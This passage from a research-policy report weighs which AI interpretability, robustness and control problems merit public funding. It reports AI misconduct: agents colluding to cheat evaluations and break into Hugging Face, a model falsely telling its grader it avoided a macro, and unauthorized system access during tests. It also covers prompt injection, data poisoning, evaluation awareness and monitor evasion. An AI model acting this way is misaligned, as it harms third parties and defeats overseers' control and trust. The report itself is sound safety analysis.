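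On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had concentrated on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic science, but some of it now describes what models do at a higher level than individual components.

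Many people had stopped trying to interpret individual neurons, the basic units of a network, because a neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network has too few neurons to give each concept its own, so it packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, supports researchers who still want a full account of networks. It argues that the field misread the evidence, and that the concepts in a neuron are mostly related because the neuron builds on what it already detects. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

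In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately), another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project at OpenAI, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tools have changed since then, and the new percentages depend on how the researcher distinguishes one job from two. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that outsiders don't know whether it applies to companies' models with unpublished designs.

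If these results hold up, they remove a serious obstacle to the ambitious programme. But knowing what each neuron responds to still wouldn't explain why an agent split an invoice into three payments. Google DeepMind wants researchers to continue ambitious work but judge it by whether it solves real tasks, which seems a fair test for both sides.

### What agents make harder

Most of the experiments above explain a single answer. DARPA's AI Forge programme sets university researchers five interpretability challenges, most of which concern extending explanations to long tasks, closed systems or large numbers of deployments.

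**Explaining a sequence of actions.** DARPA wants methods that can reconstruct an agent's state and show how far ahead it was planning. When a monitor detects a problem, the tools should produce hypotheses that researchers can test. One suggestion is to build behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, which might link odd behaviour to a particular stage of training. Some early work looks at longer stretches of text. For example, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced sparse autoencoders that work with averages over a whole turn of a conversation, though an agent's job may contain hundreds of turns.

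An agent's failure can be hard to trace when the cause lies hundreds of steps earlier. If an agent fails at step 1,000, testing each step by replaying the job without it takes 1,000 replays. If the agent fails only half the time even when the cause is present, an investigator needs about five replays per step, or 5,000 in total, to be reasonably sure that a success wasn't luck. Removing large blocks of steps at once is quicker, but it changes much more than the suspected cause. If a fraudster planted the same false instruction in two documents, removing only one of them wouldn't prevent the failure. Testing every pair of steps would take almost 500,000 combinations.

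Companies already face investigations of this kind. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, and UK AISI reported another on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The two alignment problems describe the behaviour more than they explain where it came from. A month after its first report, Anthropic was still conducting its in-depth analysis, with full access to the models.

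Investigators can sometimes find the root cause of a failure, at least when the failure is simple and they can see the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translated activations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

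**Analysing closed systems.** Most organisations that use an agent can't see inside the model or its training data. DARPA therefore asks for ways to find root causes from behaviour alone, and for tools that monitor an agent continuously and keep records that nobody can alter undetected. Replaying a job requires those records and the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn. Even a good replay only shows which input made the difference, and several internal processes might explain why.

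**Checking automated explanations.** People can't write an explanation for every action of thousands of agents, so DARPA wants systems that do it automatically, for different users and for images and sound as well as text. Operators may trust a fluent explanation that is false. To check a tool, researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether the tool finds it, use its explanation to predict the effect of a change, or run it on a random network and see whether it still produces a convincing explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried removing individual claims from a text description of an activation. On average, removing a true claim damaged the activation rebuilt from that description more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

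AI Forge extends the problem to scientific work that human experts can no longer judge unaided. DARPA wants evaluators, including automated ones, that can assess an AI system's experiments and hypotheses, as well as tests of whether those evaluators are reliable. The result would be evidence that other scientists could trace and reproduce. This challenge has less to do with a model's internals than the others do, but it also requires working out when to believe an explanation.

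**Relying on written reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and companies monitor agents by reading it. This is inexpensive, works on long tasks and needs no special equipment, but it depends on models continuing to write down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

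A model can also leave the most important part out of its written output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had to avoid using a macro (a shortcut in code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The translated activations described that line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output didn't mention this. Training a model to write more acceptable reasoning could make the problem worse by teaching it to hide the evidence while continuing the behaviour.

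This gap is urgent because companies now depend on written reasoning, and the internal monitors that might replace it have the weaknesses described above. AI Forge does not include the gap among its five interpretability challenges, although the challenge on agents mentions flawed chains of reasoning.

### Which gaps suit public money

Testing interpretability tools is probably the most clearly pressing problem. Progress on the other problems is hard to judge without good tests, and companies have little reason to pay for shared ones. A government could pay for a few hundred agent logs with causes of failure planted at known steps, and score tools on how often they find them. Some failures should have two causes, and some logs should have no planted cause, to catch tools that always name one. Any new tool should also have to beat a simple alternative, such as asking a language model to read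 the log. The test would need to be replaced regularly, because developers would otherwise tune their tools to it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that NIST, the US standards agency, develop common measures of interpretability, though it says this may be premature. Ranking whole models by interpretability does look premature, because researchers disagree about what would count as interpretable. Testing whether a tool finds a known cause of a model's behavior is more modest and could start now. Researchers have some experience working together across institutions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is a research agenda with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several universities and nonprofits.

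Work on open models also suits universities, because anyone can inspect the parameters, repeat an experiment and keep the same version of the model for years. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained translators for several open models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their lenses. A university team could use these to study long agent tasks without a company's permission. The findings may not transfer to the closed models that most people use, but a funder could help test this by arranging for a company to repeat the most promising experiments on a current model. Black-box methods avoid part of this problem, since outsiders can try them on closed models, and the organisations that most need them are customers rather than developers.

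Fully explaining a network's mechanisms suits public funding because it takes a long time. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI companies projected in 2025 that reliably understanding models' internals could take 5–10 years, far longer than the 18 months that Anthropic's team now emphasises. The field is also small. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100–200 full-time researchers work on it. Private companies are still interested, however. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, public grants might be needed to keep similar research in the open. A sensible grant would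 run for several years, with periodic checks on whether the growing account of the network predicts anything that simpler methods miss.

The case for public funding is weaker for monitors of a company's newest model, since the company has the means and motive to build them itself. Public money could instead pay for independent measurements of how much of each new model's reasoning remains readable. Companies now report this about their own models, and they might accept less readable reasoning for a faster or more capable product. Outside researchers would need the raw reasoning, and a provider that shows customers only a summary would have to agree to share it.

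## Which robustness problems are most pressing?

Robustness research is meant to prevent the agent failures that interpretability tools help investigators examine afterwards. The standard mathematics of robustness predates today's agents and assumes a much weaker attacker than the fraudster who targeted the invoice agent.

### The worst-case formula

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to minimise its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. To make a model robust, researchers instead minimise the loss that remains after an attacker has changed each input in the most damaging way:

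minimise over *θ*: the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in Δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an input such as a photograph, *y* is the right answer, *f* is the model with parameters *θ*, and *L* is the loss. The attacker picks a change *δ* from Δ, the set of permitted changes. For a photograph, Δ might allow the brightness of each pixel to change by up to 3%, which a person would barely notice. Training alternates between searching for the change that most increases the loss and adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss under that change. For small models, researchers can sometimes prove that no permitted change alters the model's answer.

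This formula fits agents poorly. Nobody can write down a sensible Δ, because whoever sends the invoice agent a document can put any text in it. The text also may not determine the right answer. An honest supplier and a fraudster may send identical letters saying "We have changed banks", so no amount of training on the text alone can teach a model to tell them apart. The agent has to check the claim against something the fraudster doesn't control.

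The maximum is also hard to find because nobody can search every possible document, so developers train against the attacks that their own search finds. Attackers can then adapt to the finished model. DARPA expects automated attackers to make thousands of attempts per second, and one of AI Forge's five robustness challenges is to develop defences that adjust during an attack. The aim is to make attacks harder without making the system useless to everyone else.

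### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material that an agent processes, such as an email, a web page, a code repository or the timber supplier's fake statement. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, a user types the unwanted instruction into the conversation. An agent often can't refuse to read what strangers send, because reading it is its job. The model also receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's document as one sequence of tokens. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) points out that developers originally designed these models to predict the next token, not to distinguish trusted instructions from other text.

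OpenAI's newer models resist direct attacks almost perfectly and indirect ones less well. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports October 2026 results in which GPT-6 Sol failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones. Two months earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on about 0.05% and 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. If the two sets of tests are comparable, direct failures fell by about four fifths and indirect failures by only about a quarter. Both sets of results come from OpenAI's test environments, and criminals' success rate against real customers could be higher or lower.

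Anthropic has made faster progress with agents that use a web browser. In May 2026, attacks on its Opus 4.8 browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without extra safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Both companies released newer models in November, so the current rates may be lower.

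These figures depend on the setting in which a model works as well as on the model itself. VentureBeat describes an attack that failed in all 200 attempts against an older model, Opus 4.6, in a restricted coding environment. The same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model was operating a graphical interface. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) also found that results varied by setting. None of 140 attacks on browser agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded, but some attacks on coding agents running the same models succeeded every time. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly for browsing, where attackers have concentrated. A firm that gives its invoice agent a new tool may therefore have much less protection than the published figures suggest.

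### The arithmetic of persistence

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, and a 99.996% chance in 1,000. That is why PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* treats a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

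Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for another older model, which can be compared with the formula:

| Attempts | Measured success against Opus 4.5 | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The likely explanation is that nearly all attacks fail in some situations while in others one soon succeeds, much as METR's agents always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others. This helps firms in the first kind of situation but doesn't much hinder a fraudster who can choose the victim. If 10,000 firms use the same invoice agent and a document fools it at 1% of them, a fraudster who sends the document to all of them will be paid by about 100.

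The formula also shows the value of noticing an attack early. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, limiting an attacker to 10 attempts instead of 1,000 cuts the chance of a breach from near certainty to about 10%. A developer that allowed all 1,000 attempts would have to cut the success rate per attempt to 0.01% to get the same result. But limiting attempts only works if the firm can tell that they come from the same attacker, and a fraudster can easily open new email accounts. AI Forge calls for research on detection that looks for patterns across interactions instead of judging each message separately.

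### Attacks on the model itself

An attacker can also act long before anyone uses a model, by planting documents in its training data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of every size tested, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The behaviour was harmless (the model produced gibberish when a certain phrase appeared), and the researchers didn't know whether the result would hold for much larger models or more complicated behaviour.

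The finding matters because, if a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, a larger training set doesn't make poisoning harder. Many people had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the data. If that share were one in a million, an attacker would need 1,000 documents in a training set of a billion, but 100,000 in a set of 100 billion.

DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee that data collected from the internet is clean. AI Forge therefore seeks ways to limit the damage, including tests that detect a planted behaviour even when nobody can find the files that caused it, and methods that limit how much any part of the data can influence the model. One such method divides the data among many models and has them vote, so that each file can change only one vote. Even with a unanimous vote, withstanding 250 poisoned files would require at least 501 models,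 each trained on about 0.2% of the data. No company would build its best model that way, so more practical methods would be useful even if their guarantees were weaker.

A system that keeps learning while in use gives an attacker more opportunities. The building firm can delete a false account number from its agent's memory, but information absorbed into a model's parameters is much harder to remove. AI Forge seeks ways to do this without retraining the whole model, and ways to tell a slow poisoning attack from a real change in the world. DARPA holds that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, since a military system may have to adapt faster than periodic retraining allows. A bank that could wait a month for the next version might reasonably decide against continual learning.

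Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes such models, asks in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) for safeguards that survive this retraining. It suggests testing them against types of attack that the developers didn't train on. It also welcomes negative results, including proofs that lasting safeguards are impossible beyond some point. AI Forge's robustness challenges don't mention this problem, although DARPA's description of poisoning covers harmful data at every stage of training.

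### Groups of agents

Companies increasingly use agents in groups, and a group can behave worse than its members would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders who each wrote one part of a program. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the study repeated the experiment with five models.

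One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500 and a missed case is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Doing both was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that meets the 95% goal, brings the average to $1,445. The programs they wrote show which goal the agents gave up.

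Teams gave up safety more often than the single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but no more than about 5 for the other two models. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A company apparently can't predict from a good result on one task how its team will behave on another.

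Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders stuck to their own part of the program, so teams were less likely to test the finished product, discover that it would harm patients, or fix it once they knew. Differences in those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker for the recommender. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification and give one coder the authority to change any part of the program to meet it.

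A company can reorganise a team of agents that it owns, but this is harder when the agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares groups of such agents with a single coordinator that serves every user. In its 77 scenarios, users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a project. The groups did worse on average in all four settings, even when the agents could send each other messages.

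Groups of agents fell short for different reasons. With a shared computing budget, groups running Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the coordinator. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four to sixteen. In group orders and bookings, one user always had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Another agent almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but it arrived before that agent committed in only 47–67% of cases.

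Some of these failures are easy to fix once found. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked an agent from checking out until it had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 bookings succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference, although a team leader had helped a lot with the computing budget. In the clinic, firmer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 groups from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% with a coordinator. There may be no general remedy, in which case a research programme would do more good by finding failures in many settings than by perfecting one design.

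Agents that run on the same model can also interfere with each other by reasoning alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents running on a model called Sol chose between shared resources. They completed an average of 5.12 out of eight jobs when they all saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different number. Gemini improved similarly, but Haiku made the same choice whatever number it saw.

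None of these experiments involved an attacker, but AI Forge's challenge on groups of agents covers attacks in which an adversary takes over one agent and uses it to deceive the rest. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have had protocols that let honest machines agree as long as fewer than a third of the group is subverted, so a group of nine can tolerate two. That guarantee helps little if all nine run on the same model and one document fools them all. DARPA also wants groups to detect and isolate a subverted agent and carry on with the job. Teams that don't test their finished work when every agent is honest seem unlikely to notice sabotage, so it makes sense to start with the ordinary failures.

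### What would make a test credible

Published defences often fail because their inventors tested them on existing attacks. A filter can pass such a test by learning to recognise the wording of those attacks, but an attacker who knows about the filter can change the wording. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reported tests against only known attacks, and only on the model's connections to other software.

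Saban's results show how much an attack's wording can matter. Earlier papers had reported success rates of 42–98% against agents that use a browser or a computer. Saban rewrote the same types of attack by hand as fixed templates, and these failed all 140 times. Some of the difference arises because the earlier figures came mostly from models that companies have since retired, but Saban attributes most of it to the earlier attackers' use of machine-optimised wording. A developer who tested only the templates would report a perfect defence without having tested it against an attacker who searches for more effective wording.

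A test in which all 140 attack attempts fail is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a success.

A credible test would therefore let attackers study the defence, give them a stated budget and time to adapt, and report how their success grows with the number of attempts. The attackers should not work for the developer. The test should cover each setting in which the agent will operate, because an average can hide a setting where the defence fails every time. It should also include many harmless documents, since an agent that ignores every attachment would resist all the attacks in them but be useless. In its benchmark challenge, which covers much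 of this, AI Forge asks for common definitions of attacks, measurements under adaptive attack, and results repeatable enough for an official to rely on when approving a system. Testers would still have to deal with evaluation awareness.

Public competitions come closest so far to testing models against determined attackers. Gray Swan's *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, says Gray Swan now repeats the competition every few months with UK AISI, CAISI (the US Commerce Department centre that tests AI models) and the main developers. The new rounds keep the test current, but a foreign intelligence service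 could spend a year on an attack, so even these rates may understate what a determined attacker can do.

University researchers also see little of what the competitions produce. Gray Swan published 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks. All 95 were against the open model Qwen, and none worked on closed models. Each developer received the attacks on its own models, and only the two government institutes received the full set. There are good reasons not to publish working attacks, but a government that already holds the data could let vetted researchers use it under supervision, which would cost far less than collecting it again.

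### What customers already pay for

The rapid improvement in browser agents suggests that companies already respond to customers' demand for protection against planted instructions. Microsoft, for example, has developed FIDES, which PYMNTS describes as blocking indirect prompt injection by controlling the flow of information. This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on recognising an attacker's wording. For the invoice agent, it could mean holding any payment to an account number that came from an attachment, which would also delay payment to an honest supplier who had changed banks.

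Companies even pay for some testing that helps their rivals. Reflection is sponsoring a three-week public bug bounty on prompt injection together with other frontier companies. This is evidence that some companies will fund shared tests, at least for problems that customers ask about. A public grant for another filter to protect one company's browser agent would probably pay for work that would happen anyway. DARPA's argument that its challenges lack an immediate commercial payoff is weakest for prompt injection, though a military agent may face attackers and conditions that no ordinary customer would pay to prepare for.

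Companies have a much weaker commercial motive to address poisoned training data. Customers can't see a hidden behaviour that has never been triggered, so they can't choose to pay more for a model without one. A company that gives away a model's parameters also earns nothing extra from safeguards that survive tampering. Thinking Machines Lab does offer outside researchers up to $50,000 each to work on this and related problems, but in credits for its own Tinker service.

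Companies have reason to fix some of the robustness problems that arise in groups of agents, but not all of them. A company that sells a team of coding agents has good reason to make the team test its own work. But when agents from several companies use the same clinic's calendar, each company is responsible only for its own agent, and none is responsible for the overall outcome. Paliskara and colleagues also say that most researchers can't yet afford experiments on groups of agents. Running the 74 scenarios in their planned public benchmark once, with groups of Opus 5 agents, takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

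## Which control problems are most pressing?

Some of the failures described so far involved no attacker. The teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied neglected safety on their own, and the invoice agent split a £24,000 payment to clear its queue. Control research aims to give the people in charge of such agents limits on what an agent may do, oversight that keeps up with it, a reliable way to stop or correct it, and evidence that these measures work. UK AISI uses the term narrowly, asking how people can control AI systems "even if they are somewhat misaligned". DARPA sets five control challenges, which also cover building models that need less containment.

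### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented failure of control came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the failure. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

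About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings for Redwood, they took four hours to develop a cheat that worked on the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

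OpenAI first treated the break-in as a security problem. Its paper *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* instead attributes the break-in to the models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. If that is right, stronger barriers around the agents are only part of the remedy. Researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents.

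According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), many of the agents recognised that hacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, but most of those carried on. One decided against deleting Hugging Face's infrastructure on ethical grounds but kept using the access it had stolen. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did, which is worrying for any company that relies on its agents to report each other.

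The setting was unusual because OpenAI had asked the agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and the attack came mainly from a highly capable model that only OpenAI's staff used. An invoice agent has different tools and a different task. But a safeguard designed for single agents failed against a group, and the same could happen at a company that runs its agents in teams.

### Setting limits and knowing what is running

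DARPA wants researchers to design provably secure sandboxes instead of relying on today's collections of good practice. It is particularly interested in sandboxes for automated science, where an agent that goes wrong could cause physical harm, and for work across classification levels, where an agent that reads both secret and public files might put a secret into a public summary.

A proof that an agent can't send data through any of ten listed channels doesn't rule out a leak through an unlisted one. Strict limits on an agent also make it less useful, because a person has to do whatever it isn't allowed to do.

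The building firm also has to know which agent it is limiting. Its software supplier might replace the underlying model overnight, or use other agents to write the new version's code and training data. DARPA calls for a verifiable record of where each component came from, who or what wrote it, and what has changed since the last version. Cryptographic signatures can show that nobody has altered a component. Developers can find changes in behaviour by comparing the old and new versions on the same jobs.

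Comparing a new version of a system with the old one works better for detecting common changes than rare ones. If the new version makes a harmful mistake on one job in 10,000, a comparison on 1,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of missing it. Each company can keep records of its own components, but a complete history needs a format that every supplier in the chain accepts. No single supplier has much reason to pay for developing that format, so it is a good candidate for public funding.

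### Checking a million actions

Oversight gets harder as agents do more, even if they become no less trustworthy. The company in the earlier example has agents that take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. With a better automatic check, which still catches 90% of harmful actions but wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, it would get nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

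For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, roughly a hundredth of what it was. The alternatives look like this if a reviewer spends ten minutes on each case and works eight hours a day:

| Method | Cases for people to review per day | Reviewers needed | Harmful actions found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | 1,000,000 | about 20,800 | at most 10 |
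| A person reviews a random sample | 1,000 | 21 | 0.01 on average |
| Automatic check | about 1,009 | 21 | 9 |
| Automatic check, then a second independent one | about 9 | 1 | about 8 |

The apparent advantage of the last row depends on the two checks being independent. If both run on the same model, the second will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Random sampling is nearly useless for finding rare harm, but it measures common problems well, including ones the automatic check wasn't built to detect.

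All four methods also evaluate actions one at a time. Ten harmful actions in one plan are easier to stop than ten unrelated ones, since catching the first can expose the rest. But a plan may consist of steps that each look harmless, and a message from one agent to another may mean little until someone reads the other 70,000 messages.

The timing of review also matters. If people approve only high-stakes actions in advance, as DARPA suggests, and 1% of the million daily actions qualify, they would still have 10,000 approvals to give each day. At two minutes each, that would occupy about 42 people working eight-hour days. Monitoring software can review the remaining actions afterwards, which is soon enough to correct a misfiled document but too late to stop a bank transfer.

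The numbers may soon be much larger. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) warned a US Senate subcommittee that companies that automate AI research will have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would then be like a board of directors, relying on explanations that AI systems wrote. At 300 million actions a day, the automatic check in the example would produce 300,000 false alarms and require more than 6,000 reviewers. In practice, other AI systems would do most of the reviewing, and the company would need a reason to trust them.

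### Stopping an agent safely

Spotting a problem is only useful if somebody can act on it in time. If an agent acts every two seconds and its monitor takes a minute to respond, the agent will have taken another 30 actions by then. DARPA suggests several ways to intervene automatically, including overriding the agent's instructions, withdrawing its tools and steering its activations.

Stopping an agent can also do damage. An invoice agent that halts after marking a bill as paid but before sending the money leaves the firm with false accounts. If every alarm in the earlier example shut an agent down, the company would have about 1,000 needless shutdowns a day. A sensible system would hold a single payment on weak evidence and stop the whole agent only on strong evidence. It would also need to return the agent to a known good state, which DARPA includes in the challenge and which may be harder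 than stopping it.

Agents would need less oversight if they stopped themselves when unsure. DARPA's first control challenge is to build models that detect the limits of their competence and request help when the stakes are high. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions and refers the 50 it is least sure about to a person. If its uncertainty estimates are good, those 50 might include eight of the mistakes. A random 50 would have only about a 40% chance of including any.

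OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the incident, so giving agents an acceptable way to report failure may help. But knowing when to ask mostly helps with honest mistakes. The agents that knew they were outside their assignment still asked one another, rather than a person, what was allowed.

### Tests that agents recognise

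Companies usually find out whether an agent is safe by testing it before release. Evaluation awareness undermines this, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. If a model misbehaves at rate *q* when it thinks the situation is real, but recognises a share *r* of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the tester measures a misbehaviour rate of *q*(1 − *r*).

If a model's true rate of misbehaviour is 1% but it always behaves well when it recognises a test, recognising 26% of tests (the higher of the two figures that Anthropic published in May) would lower the measured rate only slightly, to 0.74%. At 90% recognition the measured rate would be 0.1%, and at 99% it would be 0.01%. The error could be larger even at low rates of recognition, because the tests most likely to elicit misbehaviour may also look the most artificial.

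Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models are becoming so aware of their situation that experiments will soon reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human constraints. He expects models to seem increasingly aligned, whether or not they are.

Tests probably still carry some information, because researchers can make them more realistic or interfere with the model's awareness of being tested, and both have changed the results. The Hugging Face incident also fits poorly with the theory that awareness produces good behaviour. The agents knew that something was scoring them, since they were trying to fool it, and they behaved terribly. Awareness can therefore distort a test in either direction, and a tester who doesn't know which can't simply add a safety margin.

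DARPA asks for tests that predict how an AI system will behave in use. It wants testers to change conditions during a task, probe for deception and goal drift, and estimate the risk of rare disasters instead of average performance. A funder could check whether such tests predict failures by having testers publish an agent's expected failure rate before its release and comparing it with the agent's record a year later. The company would have to share that record, and outsiders would have to agree in advance on what counts as a failure.

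Lawmakers have begun asking for this kind of evidence. In her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asks Britain's AI minister how confident the government is that companies test their models well enough before release, and whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident.

### Which aims does training instil?

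Testers would have less to worry about if they knew a model's goals. Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader gives high scores only to the right behaviour, a model whose goal is to help the user behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score. They behave differently when the grader is wrong, as with the invoice agent whose training rewarded it for an empty queue.

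The agents in the Hugging Face incident paid attention to the scoring system, as one would expect of models pursuing a high score. But an incident alone isn't enough to determine which part of training caused this behavior.

Researchers could run a controlled experiment to test whether a model aims to satisfy its grader or its users. They would teach the model that the two want different things, then observe which it follows. Repeating the experiment on checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training, would show whether further training makes the model more likely to follow the grader.

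The mix of training tasks may also matter. One hypothesis is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking a high score. In a simplified example, a model makes 1,000 successful attempts in training. If they are all on one kind of task, a trick that suits that task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can each be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick can be reinforced only ten times, while the general habit can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times.

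The hypothesis is uncomfortable because developers also use varied training to make models useful for many jobs. Universities could run some of the experiments needed to test it on small open models, varying the mix of tasks while holding computing power constant. Small models may be too weak to reason about their graders, in which case researchers will need checkpoints of larger models from AI companies. A company has some reason to study this for its own next model, but a general answer would help all its rivals too, so the case for public funding is strong.

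### Is oversight keeping up?

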